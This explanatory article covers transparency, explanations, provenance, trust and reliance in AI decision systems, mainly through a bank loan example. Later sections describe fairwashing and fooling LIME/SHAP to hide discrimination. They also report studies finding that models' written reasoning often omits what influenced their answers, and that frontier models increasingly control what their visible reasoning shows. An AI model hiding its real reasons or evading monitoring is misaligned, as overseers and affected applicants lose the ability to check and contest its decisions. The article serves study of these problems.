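# How transparency, explanations and data provenance affect trust and the sense of control in AI decision systems

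## What are transparency, explanation and provenance, and what do trust and control mean?

AI decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions, such as whether a bank should lend, what a scan shows, or which applicants an employer should interview. Many use machine learning, in which developers train a model on records of past cases instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting rules are often hard to explain, even for experts, so people who use such a system or are subject to its decisions may not know why it produced a given output.

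The usual remedy is disclosure. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, a policy text from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends that those who build and run AI systems give plain information, where feasible, on the data sources, factors and logic behind an output. This information should allow the people affected to understand and challenge the output. The text also counts efforts to "increase acceptance and trust" as an aspect of transparency.

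Transparency generally means making information available about a system's rules, performance, data or limits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines it as stakeholders having access to relevant information about a given system. This definition depends heavily on what counts as relevant. The OECD does not generally ask firms to publish source code or proprietary data sets, partly because such material may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome.

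### One loan application

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan of £8,000. The bank's AI system scores every application from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing any that score below 60. This applicant scores 52. A loan officer sees the recommendation and makes the decision.

The bank could disclose the system's decision logic, the general rule for turning inputs into outputs. The rule might add points for income and a long credit history, subtract points for heavy use of credit cards, and subtract 20 for any debt sent to a collection agency in the past 24 months. The rule is the same for every applicant, and the bank could publish it without mentioning any applicant.

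It could also give the reasons for this one score. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, in a form a person can use. Here it might be that the collection debt lowered the score by 20 points, and that without it the score would have been 72 and the recommendation would have been approval. An explanation can be wrong. If the model is too complex to read directly, a second method has to reconstruct how it produced the output, and may miss what the model did. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output.

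Data provenance, or lineage, is a record of where data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. The applicant typed in the income figure. The collection debt came from a credit bureau, which got it from a phone company and matched it to the applicant's file by name and address. Such matches can be wrong. In *Trust in data engineering*, Oppold and Herschel (2022) describe how a credit-scoring company merges newly reported records into its master database, and how an uncertain match may be passed to an employee when there is no unique identifier, such as a social security number. If the bureau attached a stranger's debt to this applicant, the score is wrong even if the bank's rule is sensible and the explanation is faithful. The applicant could spot the false debt in the explanation, but would need the provenance record to trace it back to the bureau. Provenance also covers the model's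 training data, including which past loans it learned from and which years and customers those loans came from.

Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in Financial Services*, similarly distinguish system transparency, which is access to a system's logic, from process transparency, which is access to information about its design, development and deployment. PyKale's *Process transparency*, a teaching page that uses their distinction, argues that a full understanding requires both. In its loan example, applicants who do not know what data the system held about them cannot tell that the decision was mistaken.

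An experiment by FCA researchers illustrates the difference between a mistake in the data and a mistake in the rule. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 British adults invented credit decisions. Depending on their group, participants saw the available data and its sources, the weight of each factor, a mixture of the two, or the mixture plus the exact rule. In one faulty refusal, the algorithm had counted a collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile, so participants could find the error by comparing the two. In another, it refused someone who earned £180,000 and used only 11% of their available credit, because it considered only a collection account. The data in that case was accurate, so a participant who objected had to dispute the rule.

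### Who needs to know what

The loan officer is the decision maker, the person who uses the system's output to decide. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. An auditor, from inside the bank or from a regulator, has to judge whether the system as a whole is sound and lawful, but does not decide on this loan.

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank much like this one. Its loan officer wants to know whether a particular recommendation is justified, and can get some assurance from seeing similar applicants who received the same result. Its refused applicant wants to know which few factors to change before applying again. A bank executive or a regulator wants to know how the model behaves overall and cares little about either case. Explanations of a single output are called "local" and explanations of the whole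 model "global", and one is a poor substitute for the other. An auditor who learns that one person lost 20 points over a collection debt still knows almost nothing about whether the bank discriminates. To find out, the auditor needs test results and data records as well as the rule. The European PANELFIT guidelines ask developers to document their data sets, including how they gathered and labelled them, so that others can audit the system and find out why a decision was wrong.

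Even an accurate explanation can be useless to the applicant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, argues that credit applicants cannot act on explanations limited to technical details, and cites evidence that people are unsure how to interpret several common types of explanation. For example, a chart of factor weights may suit the developer who built the model, but it does not show a refused applicant whom to contact about someone else's debt on their record.

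### Trust, and whether the system deserves it

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system whose behaviour is uncertain. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat risk as a precondition, so a person can trust a system only if something could go wrong for them. The loan officer risks approving a borrower who defaults, and the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserved or charged a higher interest rate on it. The definition fits applicants less well than officers because many applicants have no say in whether the bank uses the system, and being exposed to a risk they never accepted does not show that they trust it.

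People also trust a system to do particular things. A loan officer may trust it to predict defaults but not to treat men and women alike. Jacovi and colleagues call each such expectation a contract, and argue that talking about trust in AI means little without specifying the contract.

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. A trustworthy system deserves trust, which for Jacovi and colleagues means that it can keep the contract. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted their trust, though neither reflects the quality of the software. A polished screen can also affect trust regardless of that quality. Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this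 by measuring trust, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. If the bank replaced its scoring model with a coin toss and the officer's trust did not change after months of use, that trust had been based on something other than the model's trustworthiness.

More trust is therefore good only when the system deserves it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits automation researchers Lee and See with the term "trust calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads people to misuse the system, and too little leads them to neglect a useful tool. So a good explanation will sometimes reduce trust. If it reveals that the bank's model ignores income, the officer should trust the model less, but an evaluation that only measures whether trust increased would record a failure.

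Explanations can also raise trust for a good reason. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than chance, but is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets the officer tell when to trust the model.

### Reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's recommendation. Trust often encourages it, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. An officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may follow a system she doubts, which *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls "reliance without trust". A colleague who trusts the system may still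 overrule it because he has more confidence in his own judgement.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that studies of calibrated trust and studies of appropriate reliance measure largely the same thing, such as how often users go along with the AI. So a report that an explanation "increased trust" may mean that people reported more trust on a questionnaire, or that they agreed with the AI more often. These are different findings, and neither shows whether the AI was right.

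Overreliance means following wrong recommendations, and is measured as the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. Underreliance means rejecting correct recommendations, and is measured as the share of correct recommendations that people reject. Appropriate reliance means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

### A hundred decisions

Suppose the bank's system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 80 are right. The loan officer follows 72 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Her underreliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%, and her overreliance is 16 out of 20, or 80%. She decides correctly in 76 cases because she follows 72 right recommendations and rejects 4 wrong ones.

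Now the bank adds an explanation to each recommendation, and the only effect is that the officer follows more of them. She follows 95% of the correct recommendations and 95% of the incorrect ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
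| Overreliance | 80% | 95% |
| System errors caught | 4 | 1 |
| Final accuracy | 76% | 77% |

Accuracy has gone up by a point. The officer gets four more cases right by accepting good advice they would have rejected before, and three more wrong by accepting bad advice they would have caught. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanation would look like a modest success, even though the officer now does almost no checking.

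According to Schoeffer and colleagues, if a system is right with probability *p*, and a person follows a share *f* of its recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad, the expected accuracy is *fp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). For a system that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.2 + 0.6*f*, so each ten-point increase in blind agreement raises expected accuracy by six points. At 95% agreement the result is 77%, exactly what the officer achieves with explanations. Without explanations, she followed 88 recommendations and made 76 correct decisions, while blind agreement at that rate would have produced about 73. Her own judgement therefore added roughly three correct decisions in a hundred, and the explanation removed that gain.

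The system on its own would have scored 80, better than the officer in either condition, so on accuracy alone the bank should let it decide without her. But accuracy counts every error alike, whereas wrongly refusing an applicant and lending to someone who defaults are different harms to different people. The case for removing her also holds only if the system stays as accurate as it was. If a recession cut the system's accuracy to 60% and the officer's habits stayed the same, following 95% of its recommendations, right or wrong, would give 59 correct decisions in 100, while her earlier, more sceptical habits would give 62.

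Definitions vary between studies, which matters when comparing their results. Schoeffer and colleagues define overreliance in aggregate, as following a larger share of recommendations than the share that is correct. If 80 of 100 recommendations were correct, an officer who followed exactly 80 would show neither overreliance nor underreliance, even if the 20 she rejected were all correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 measured plain accuracy, the most common measure, while 13 measured case-by-case overreliance and 8 measured underreliance.

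Case-by-case counting also has a weakness. In some of her 16 wrong agreements, the officer might have made the same mistake without the system's advice. To separate coincidence from influence, most of the experiments in the review had people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. This measures the advice's influence more accurately, but few loan officers make decisions this way in practice.

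### Control and autonomy

The sense of control is the feeling of being able to influence a decision, while actual control is the influence itself. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that actual control requires people who understand how the system decides, who can intervene effectively, and to whom responsibility can be traced. They insist that an intervention must take effect, so a physician who disputes a diagnosis has no control if the software then overrules her correction. An override button on the loan officer's screen could give her a strong sense of control but hardly any actual control if head office routinely reversed her overrides.

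After a refusal, the applicant's actual control depends mostly on contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed. A letter that advises paying off the debt may make the applicant feel capable. But if the debt belongs to another person, the applicant needs someone at the bank with the power to correct the file and score the application again.

Autonomy differs from control and means deciding by one's own reasons and values, without pressure or manipulation. An officer whose overrides always stand has actual control, but she has less autonomy if her manager marks her down for each override or if the bank words its explanations to win her agreement.

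Trust and the sense of control need not rise together. In the experiment reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants who followed more of the AI's wrong advice tended to feel closer to it, on a scale that included trust (a correlation of 0.22), and to feel less autonomous (−0.15). Both correlations are weak, and they don't show whether the feelings or the reliance on wrong advice came first. Still, they have opposite signs, which is a reason to measure trust and felt autonomy separately.

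### Two beliefs about openness

The first belief is that disclosure builds trust and control. Jacovi and colleagues describe the claim that it builds trust as common in research on explainable AI. Oppold and Herschel found data engineering researchers making a similar claim about provenance, but in 2022 they knew of no study that had validated it. On control, Liu and Xu state outright that only people who understand how an AI reaches its decisions can intervene effectively.

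A related belief is that people rely uncritically on AI systems when they cannot see how those systems work. On this view, an officer who sees only a score of 52 has nothing to examine, so she accepts it. Accepting scores this way would be automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking.

The two beliefs are harder to reconcile than they seem. If openness raises trust, and trust makes people follow advice, then people should follow an open system more often than an opaque one. Yet according to the other belief, people follow the opaque system too readily. Both can be true if disclosure helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so that they follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. For the loan officer, the 72 would have to rise and the 16 would have to fall.

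## How are a system's logic and its reasons shown to people?

An explanation can help the loan officer tell right recommendations from wrong ones only if it matches what the system did. Developers can aim for this by building a model simple enough for a person to read, so that the rule itself is the explanation. They can also build whatever model predicts best, even a "black box" that nobody can read, and use a separate method to produce explanations of its outputs afterwards, called post-hoc explanations.

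### Models a person can read

In a points scorecard, each fact about a person adds or subtracts a few points, and the total corresponds to a level of risk. Lenders have used scorecards for decades, and physicians have developed hundreds of them, as Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

One of her examples is a scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release, a point for two or more prior arrests, another for a much longer record, and a point for any prior arrest under a local ordinance. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which the card converts to a risk of 73.1%. If the birth date on file is wrong and the person is really 25, anyone can work out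 by hand that the score should be 1 and the risk 50%.

A short decision tree checks a few conditions in order until it reaches an answer. Rudin's example is a rule list, which is a tree with one long branch. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 factors. The list also shows that it uses a person's sex, so a judge who considers this improper can object.

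Both models look like rules of thumb, but algorithms derived them from data. The one behind the rule list minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Newer methods produce shorter scorecards. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) presents a method that needed 60% fewer rules on average for yes-or-no predictions than an established alternative, with competitive accuracy.

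Generalized additive models are more flexible. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how they give each input its own curve and add up the results. In a loan model, the curve for income might climb steeply up to £30,000 and then flatten. A scorecard could only approximate that shape in steps. A loan officer can read ten such curves but probably couldn't follow a model with two hundred.

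### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it reproduced everything the black box computed, nobody would need the black box. So it must be wrong somewhere, and the person reading it usually can't tell where. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a refused applicant cannot know whether her case is among the other 10%.

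Rudin also thinks that black-box models are hard to combine with human judgement. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor it in themselves. She suspects that many don't know this, whereas a readable model would make the omission obvious. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

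However, readability does not guarantee understanding. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found readable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the most compact models took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, so a bank would have to try several.

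### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable, at least when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income and payment history. The usual objection to her view is that readable models make more mistakes, and that a wrongly refused applicant gains little from a clear account of the error. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

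A good deal of evidence supports her view. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a fully readable model built for a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Its developers chose this design because most algorithms perform almost equally well when the inputs are already as meaningful as FICO's 23 were.

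On other credit data, a scorecard was less accurate than a more complex model. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used a standard Taiwanese data set on credit defaults to compare a scorecard with boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the scorecard ranked the defaulter as riskier about 72% of the time and the boosted trees about 77.5%, a difference that affects many people at a large lender.

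The most accurate opaque models have also improved since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and that can then make predictions from a new table without further training. They now lead the rankings on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark of 51 data sets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published a ranking of 99 methods on it, from which these four come:

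| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, tuned boosted trees | No | 1,411 | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine, a tuned additive model | Yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| Tuned linear model | Yes | 988 | 34% |

The Elo rating reflects how often a method beats the others but not by how much. The last column is more useful here because it gives the average share of a method's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best method for each data set. By this measure, the additive model is only slightly worse than boosted trees, the main black-box rival when Rudin wrote. Both are far behind the foundation model.

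These figures probably overstate what a bank would lose, because relative error can make tiny differences look large. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), the company's report on its own foundation model, traced most of one gap between two leading models to two data sets that both had almost solved. It also found that other neural networks, tuned separately for each data set, still did best at predicting later cases from earlier ones, which is what a lender does. Those networks are also opaque, so this result doesn't strengthen the case for the scorecard. Rudin's claim holds up better against the models of 2018 than against those of 2026, and a bank can only settle it by testing both scorecards and opaque models on its own loans.

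Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. She also suggests a stronger rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

Kanziga and colleagues tried a compromise. They fitted a scorecard, trained boosted trees to correct its errors, and calculated how much of each prediction came from the scorecard:

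ρ = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

Here *p* is the probability from the scorecard and *c* is the size of the correction. If the scorecard gives 0.40 and the trees shift it by 0.10, ρ is 0.8. On the Taiwanese data the hybrid was as accurate as the boosted trees alone.

The researchers then applied the method to East African survey data, predicting who had a bank account. They classed predictions with ρ below 0.7 as opaque. The share of opaque predictions was 32 percentage points higher for people with at most a primary education than for those with secondary schooling, and 18 points higher for rural people than for urban people. Part of this may come from the formula, since the same correction of 0.10 gives a ρ of only 0.5 when the scorecard's probability is 0.10. Still, it is reasonable to worry that a system that is readable on average may be hardest to read for the people with the least power to challenge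 it.

### Feature attribution

A bank that chooses a black box can explain its outputs in many ways. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) identified twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge and tried them with 32 laypeople. Several are variations on feature attribution, which divides the credit or blame for an output among the inputs.

The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP is the usual software for calculating them, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that credit-scoring researchers increasingly pair it with boosted trees.

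Suppose another applicant to the bank scores 45, against an average of 60 for all applicants. For simplicity, suppose the model uses only income and whether the applicant has missed a payment. The method estimates what the score would be if only one of these facts were known. It keeps the applicant's income, fills in payment histories from other applicants, and averages the resulting scores. Then it keeps the applicant's payment history and does the same with other applicants' incomes.

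| What is known about the applicant | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Income only | 70 |
| Missed payment only | 40 |
| Both | 45 |

The effect of each fact depends on the order in which the facts are added. If income is added first, it raises the score from 60 to 70, and the missed payment then lowers it to 45. If the missed payment is added first, it lowers the score from 60 to 40, and income then raises it to 45. Income adds 5 points instead of 10 in the second case because a good income counts for less in this model when there is a missed payment.

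The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

- Income: ½ × (70 − 60) + ½ × (45 − 40) = +7.5
- Missed payment: ½ × (40 − 60) + ½ × (45 − 70) = −22.5

Together they make −15, exactly the difference between this applicant's 45 and the average of 60. For a model with *n* inputs, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

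φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes input *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(S) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*, which is always ½ when there are two inputs. With FICO's 23 inputs there are more than eight million sets to evaluate, so software often has to estimate the values, although a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

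LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights in that model serve as the explanation.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Software searches for the smallest such change, usually within limits the developer sets, like keeping an applicant's age fixed.

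The applicant who scored 45 might receive the explanation that without the missed payment, the score would have been 75 and the system would have recommended approval. The Shapley calculation did not produce this score of 75. The 70 in the table was an average over applicants with and without missed payments. If one applicant in six has missed a payment, five-sixths of 75 plus one-sixth of 45 gives 70.

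The missed payment accounts for −22.5 points in the Shapley values and 30 in the counterfactual. Both figures are correct, because the Shapley values show why this applicant scored 15 points below average and the counterfactual shows what would have got the applicant past 60.

Income shows the difference even more clearly. Suppose that, in this model, nobody with a missed payment can score above 50, whatever they earn. Then no pay rise would be enough for the applicant. The Shapley values don't show this limit, and because income contributed +7.5, the applicant might reasonably hope that a rise would help.

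Counterfactuals also have gaps. There may be several ways to get past 60, and the letter may mention only one. Rudin points out that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest to make, because what counts as a minimal change differs between people. Paying off $1,000 of debt is trivial for some applicants and impossible for others. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a useful letter would also say when the missed payment will stop counting.

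### Similar cases, heat maps and confidence scores

An explanation by similar cases shows the loan officer past applicants who resemble the current one and what happened to their loans. The software finds the closest matches using the developer's definition of similarity, such as a small combined difference in income, debt and length of credit history. If four of the five most similar borrowers defaulted, the officer has some evidence for a refusal that doesn't depend on the model.

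The retrieved cases also explain the recommendation if the model predicts by finding the nearest past cases and taking a vote among them. They may not explain a neural network's recommendation, because the developer's measure of similarity may have little to do with how the network computes its score.

Heat maps are roughly the image equivalent of feature attribution for tables. The software calculates how much the score for a label, such as "pneumonia", would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the most influential areas. This can reveal that a model is relying on something irrelevant. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. A heat map that highlighted the word would have been a useful warning.

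A heat map shows which pixels influenced a network's output, but not how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the same picture of a dog produces essentially the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, whichever label they are meant to explain. Someone who sees only the map for the correct label could easily conclude that the network recognised the dog for good reasons.

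A confidence score estimates how likely a recommendation is to be right but gives no reasons for it. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that recommendations with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the bank's system makes 100 recommendations. It gives 60 of them 90% confidence, and 51 of those (85%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70%, and 29 (72.5%) are right. The expected calibration error, which Kanziga and colleagues use, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 4 percentage points. The bank can measure this only on past loans, and a recession could make the same confidence scores badly wrong.

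### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers often test faithfulness by building a simple model to stand in for the black box and measuring the share of cases in which the two give the same output. They call this share fidelity. It is easy to calculate, but the two models can give the same output for different reasons.

Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in that uses race could predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not. A system that ignores race may still produce unequal results for black and white defendants, but "the score is high because he is black" would be a false account of how it works. She suggests calling such stand-ins "summaries of predictions"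 instead of explanations.

A more direct test is to change the input cited in the explanation. If the explanation cites the missed payment, the tester can remove the missed payment from the record and run the model again. In the invented example the score rises from 45 to 75, so the explanation passes. An explanation that cited the applicant's postcode would fail, because the model does not use postcodes. However, the test can produce unrealistic records. A record with a very low income and a very large mortgage may be unlike any in the training data, and the model's output for such a record is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

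Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they already know, and check whether the explanation method finds them. Another check is whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. If a £10 change in income leaves the score unchanged but reorders the reasons, at least one of the two explanations is suspect. Kanziga and colleagues cite earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP explanations can both vary materially after small changes like this, which they consider a particular concern for letters telling people why a lender refused them.

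### Two explanations of one refusal

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision without either being wrong. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant using a simple scorecard, on which income earned 10 points and credit card use earned 5. To name the main reason for the refusal, the bank has to compare these points with some reference scores.

| | Income | Card use |
|---|---|---|
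| This applicant | 10 | 5 |
| Average applicant | 20 | 20 |
| Average approved applicant | 32 | 24 |

Compared with the average applicant, this applicant scores 10 points lower on income and 15 lower on card use, so card use is the main reason for the decision. Compared with approved applicants, the applicant scores 22 points lower on income and 19 lower on card use, so income is the main reason. The model, applicant, decision and method of calculation are the same in both cases, so the main reason depends on the comparison group.

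*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports that, with boosted trees, the leading factor behind an unfavourable score changed with the credit profiles chosen for comparison. The paper treats the comparisons as serving different purposes. A refused applicant may care most about how she differs from people who were approved, while a risk manager may want to know how much the applicant's card use adds to the chance of default among otherwise similar people. So a list of "main reasons" means little unless the bank also states the comparison behind it. Choosing the comparison also gives the bank some freedom to pick the reasons it would rather give.

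### Fairwashing

A dishonest company could choose an explanation that hides discrimination. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) coined the term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. Many different simple rules can imitate a black box about equally well, so the company only has to publish one that looks fair.

Suppose a bank's loan model favours men. The bank publishes a simple rule based on income and payment history, and presents it as an explanation of the model.

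| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 points |
| The published rule | 62 of 100 | 62 of 100 | None |

The published rule matches the model in 180 of 200 cases, so the bank can truthfully report 90% fidelity. All the discrimination is in the other 20 cases, where the model approves 8 men whom the rule would refuse and refuses 12 women whom the rule would approve.

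Aïvodji and colleagues tested the idea on US census data, used to predict income, and on criminal records from Florida. They found simple rules that closely matched biased models but appeared considerably fairer. In a 2021 follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues showed that a misleading rule made for one group of people could also excuse later unfair decisions about others, and concluded that fairwashing would be hard to detect in practice. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) showed that feature attribution is vulnerable too, because a model can discriminate in credit or criminal justice while both tools give innocent-looking reasons. Researchers were still working on defences in 2025, as *SHLIME* shows.

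An auditor who can see the model's actual decisions and each applicant's sex can find any gap between men and women by counting approvals. A readable model also helps, if it is the one the bank uses, because there is no separate explanation to manipulate.

### Reasons written by a language model

Most people find charts of Shapley values hard to read, so some developers ask a language model to explain the values in a paragraph of plain English. The paragraph can be no more faithful to the system than the values are, and its fluency may make it seem much more reliable than it is.

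Lukassen and colleagues tested such paragraphs on a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. The texts came from a process that had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in an earlier study. In one task, language models acting as judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the Shapley values and the model's performance figures, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The written explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. This shows that the prose added little usable information, but the experiment did not test how people would respond to it.

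A language model that makes the recommendation itself can write out its reasoning step by step before answering. Because each new word depends on the words already written, that text can be part of what produces the answer. It is therefore more likely than an explanation written afterwards to reflect how the model reached the answer. But much of the computation never appears as text, and rewarding a model for good answers during training does not guarantee that its written reasoning is complete.

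In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In most of these cases, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. A bank could run a similar check by changing only the name on an application. If the recommendation changes from approval to refusal but the written reasons mention only income and debt, those reasons are incomplete at best.

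Models often used to need written reasoning to solve hard problems, so at least some of the real work had to appear in it. This practical safeguard is getting weaker. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning worth having because no other method can yet fully replace it.

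## Do explanations make people trust a system more?

Explanations usually make people say they trust a system slightly more. The effect varies a lot between studies and is harder to find when researchers measure what people do instead of what they say. Empty explanations and explanations for wrong answers can also raise trust, so a rise in trust does not show that people have learned anything about the system.

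### The average effect

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the cut-offs they use later in the paper. To find the studies, they searched three databases for computing papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", which returned 1,305 records. They excluded studies that lacked basic statistics, such as sample sizes and correlations, or used incorrect methods.

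The link is weak. If this figure came from an experiment that gave explanations to half of the participants, the average person with explanations would report about 0.4 standard deviations more trust than the average person without. A randomly chosen person with explanations would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person without them about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

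Atf and Lewis attribute 78% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The spread they report implies that the true correlation in a similar new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37, so a bank that added explanations might see almost no change in its loan officers' trust or quite a large one. They list the kinds of model, explanation and display that the studies used, but they did not test whether any of these accounts for the differences. They also report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews and observation, which seems inconsistent with their requirement for statistical results.

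The correlation does not show whether explanations cause trust. If researchers randomly assign who sees explanations, a difference in trust between the groups is good evidence that the explanations caused it. But in many questionnaires, the same people rate how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it. Someone who already likes the system may rate it highly on both. An accurate system may also seem both clearer and more trustworthy because it keeps giving sensible answers. Atf and Lewis give no separate figure for randomised experiments, so it is unclear how much of the 0.196 correlation reflects an effect of explanations on trust.

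### When explanations lower trust

Results are also mixed among experiments alone. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 user experiments from research on information systems and human-computer interaction. Many found that explanations raised trust. Some found no effect, and a few found that trust fell, especially when the system's accuracy was low or medium. In one, explanations raised trust only indirectly, by making the justification seem better and the system seem more transparent. The review does not pool the numbers, so it cannot establish the size of the typical effect. Many of the experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI systems, which let researchers control how often the advice was right but makes the results less certain to hold in a real workplace.

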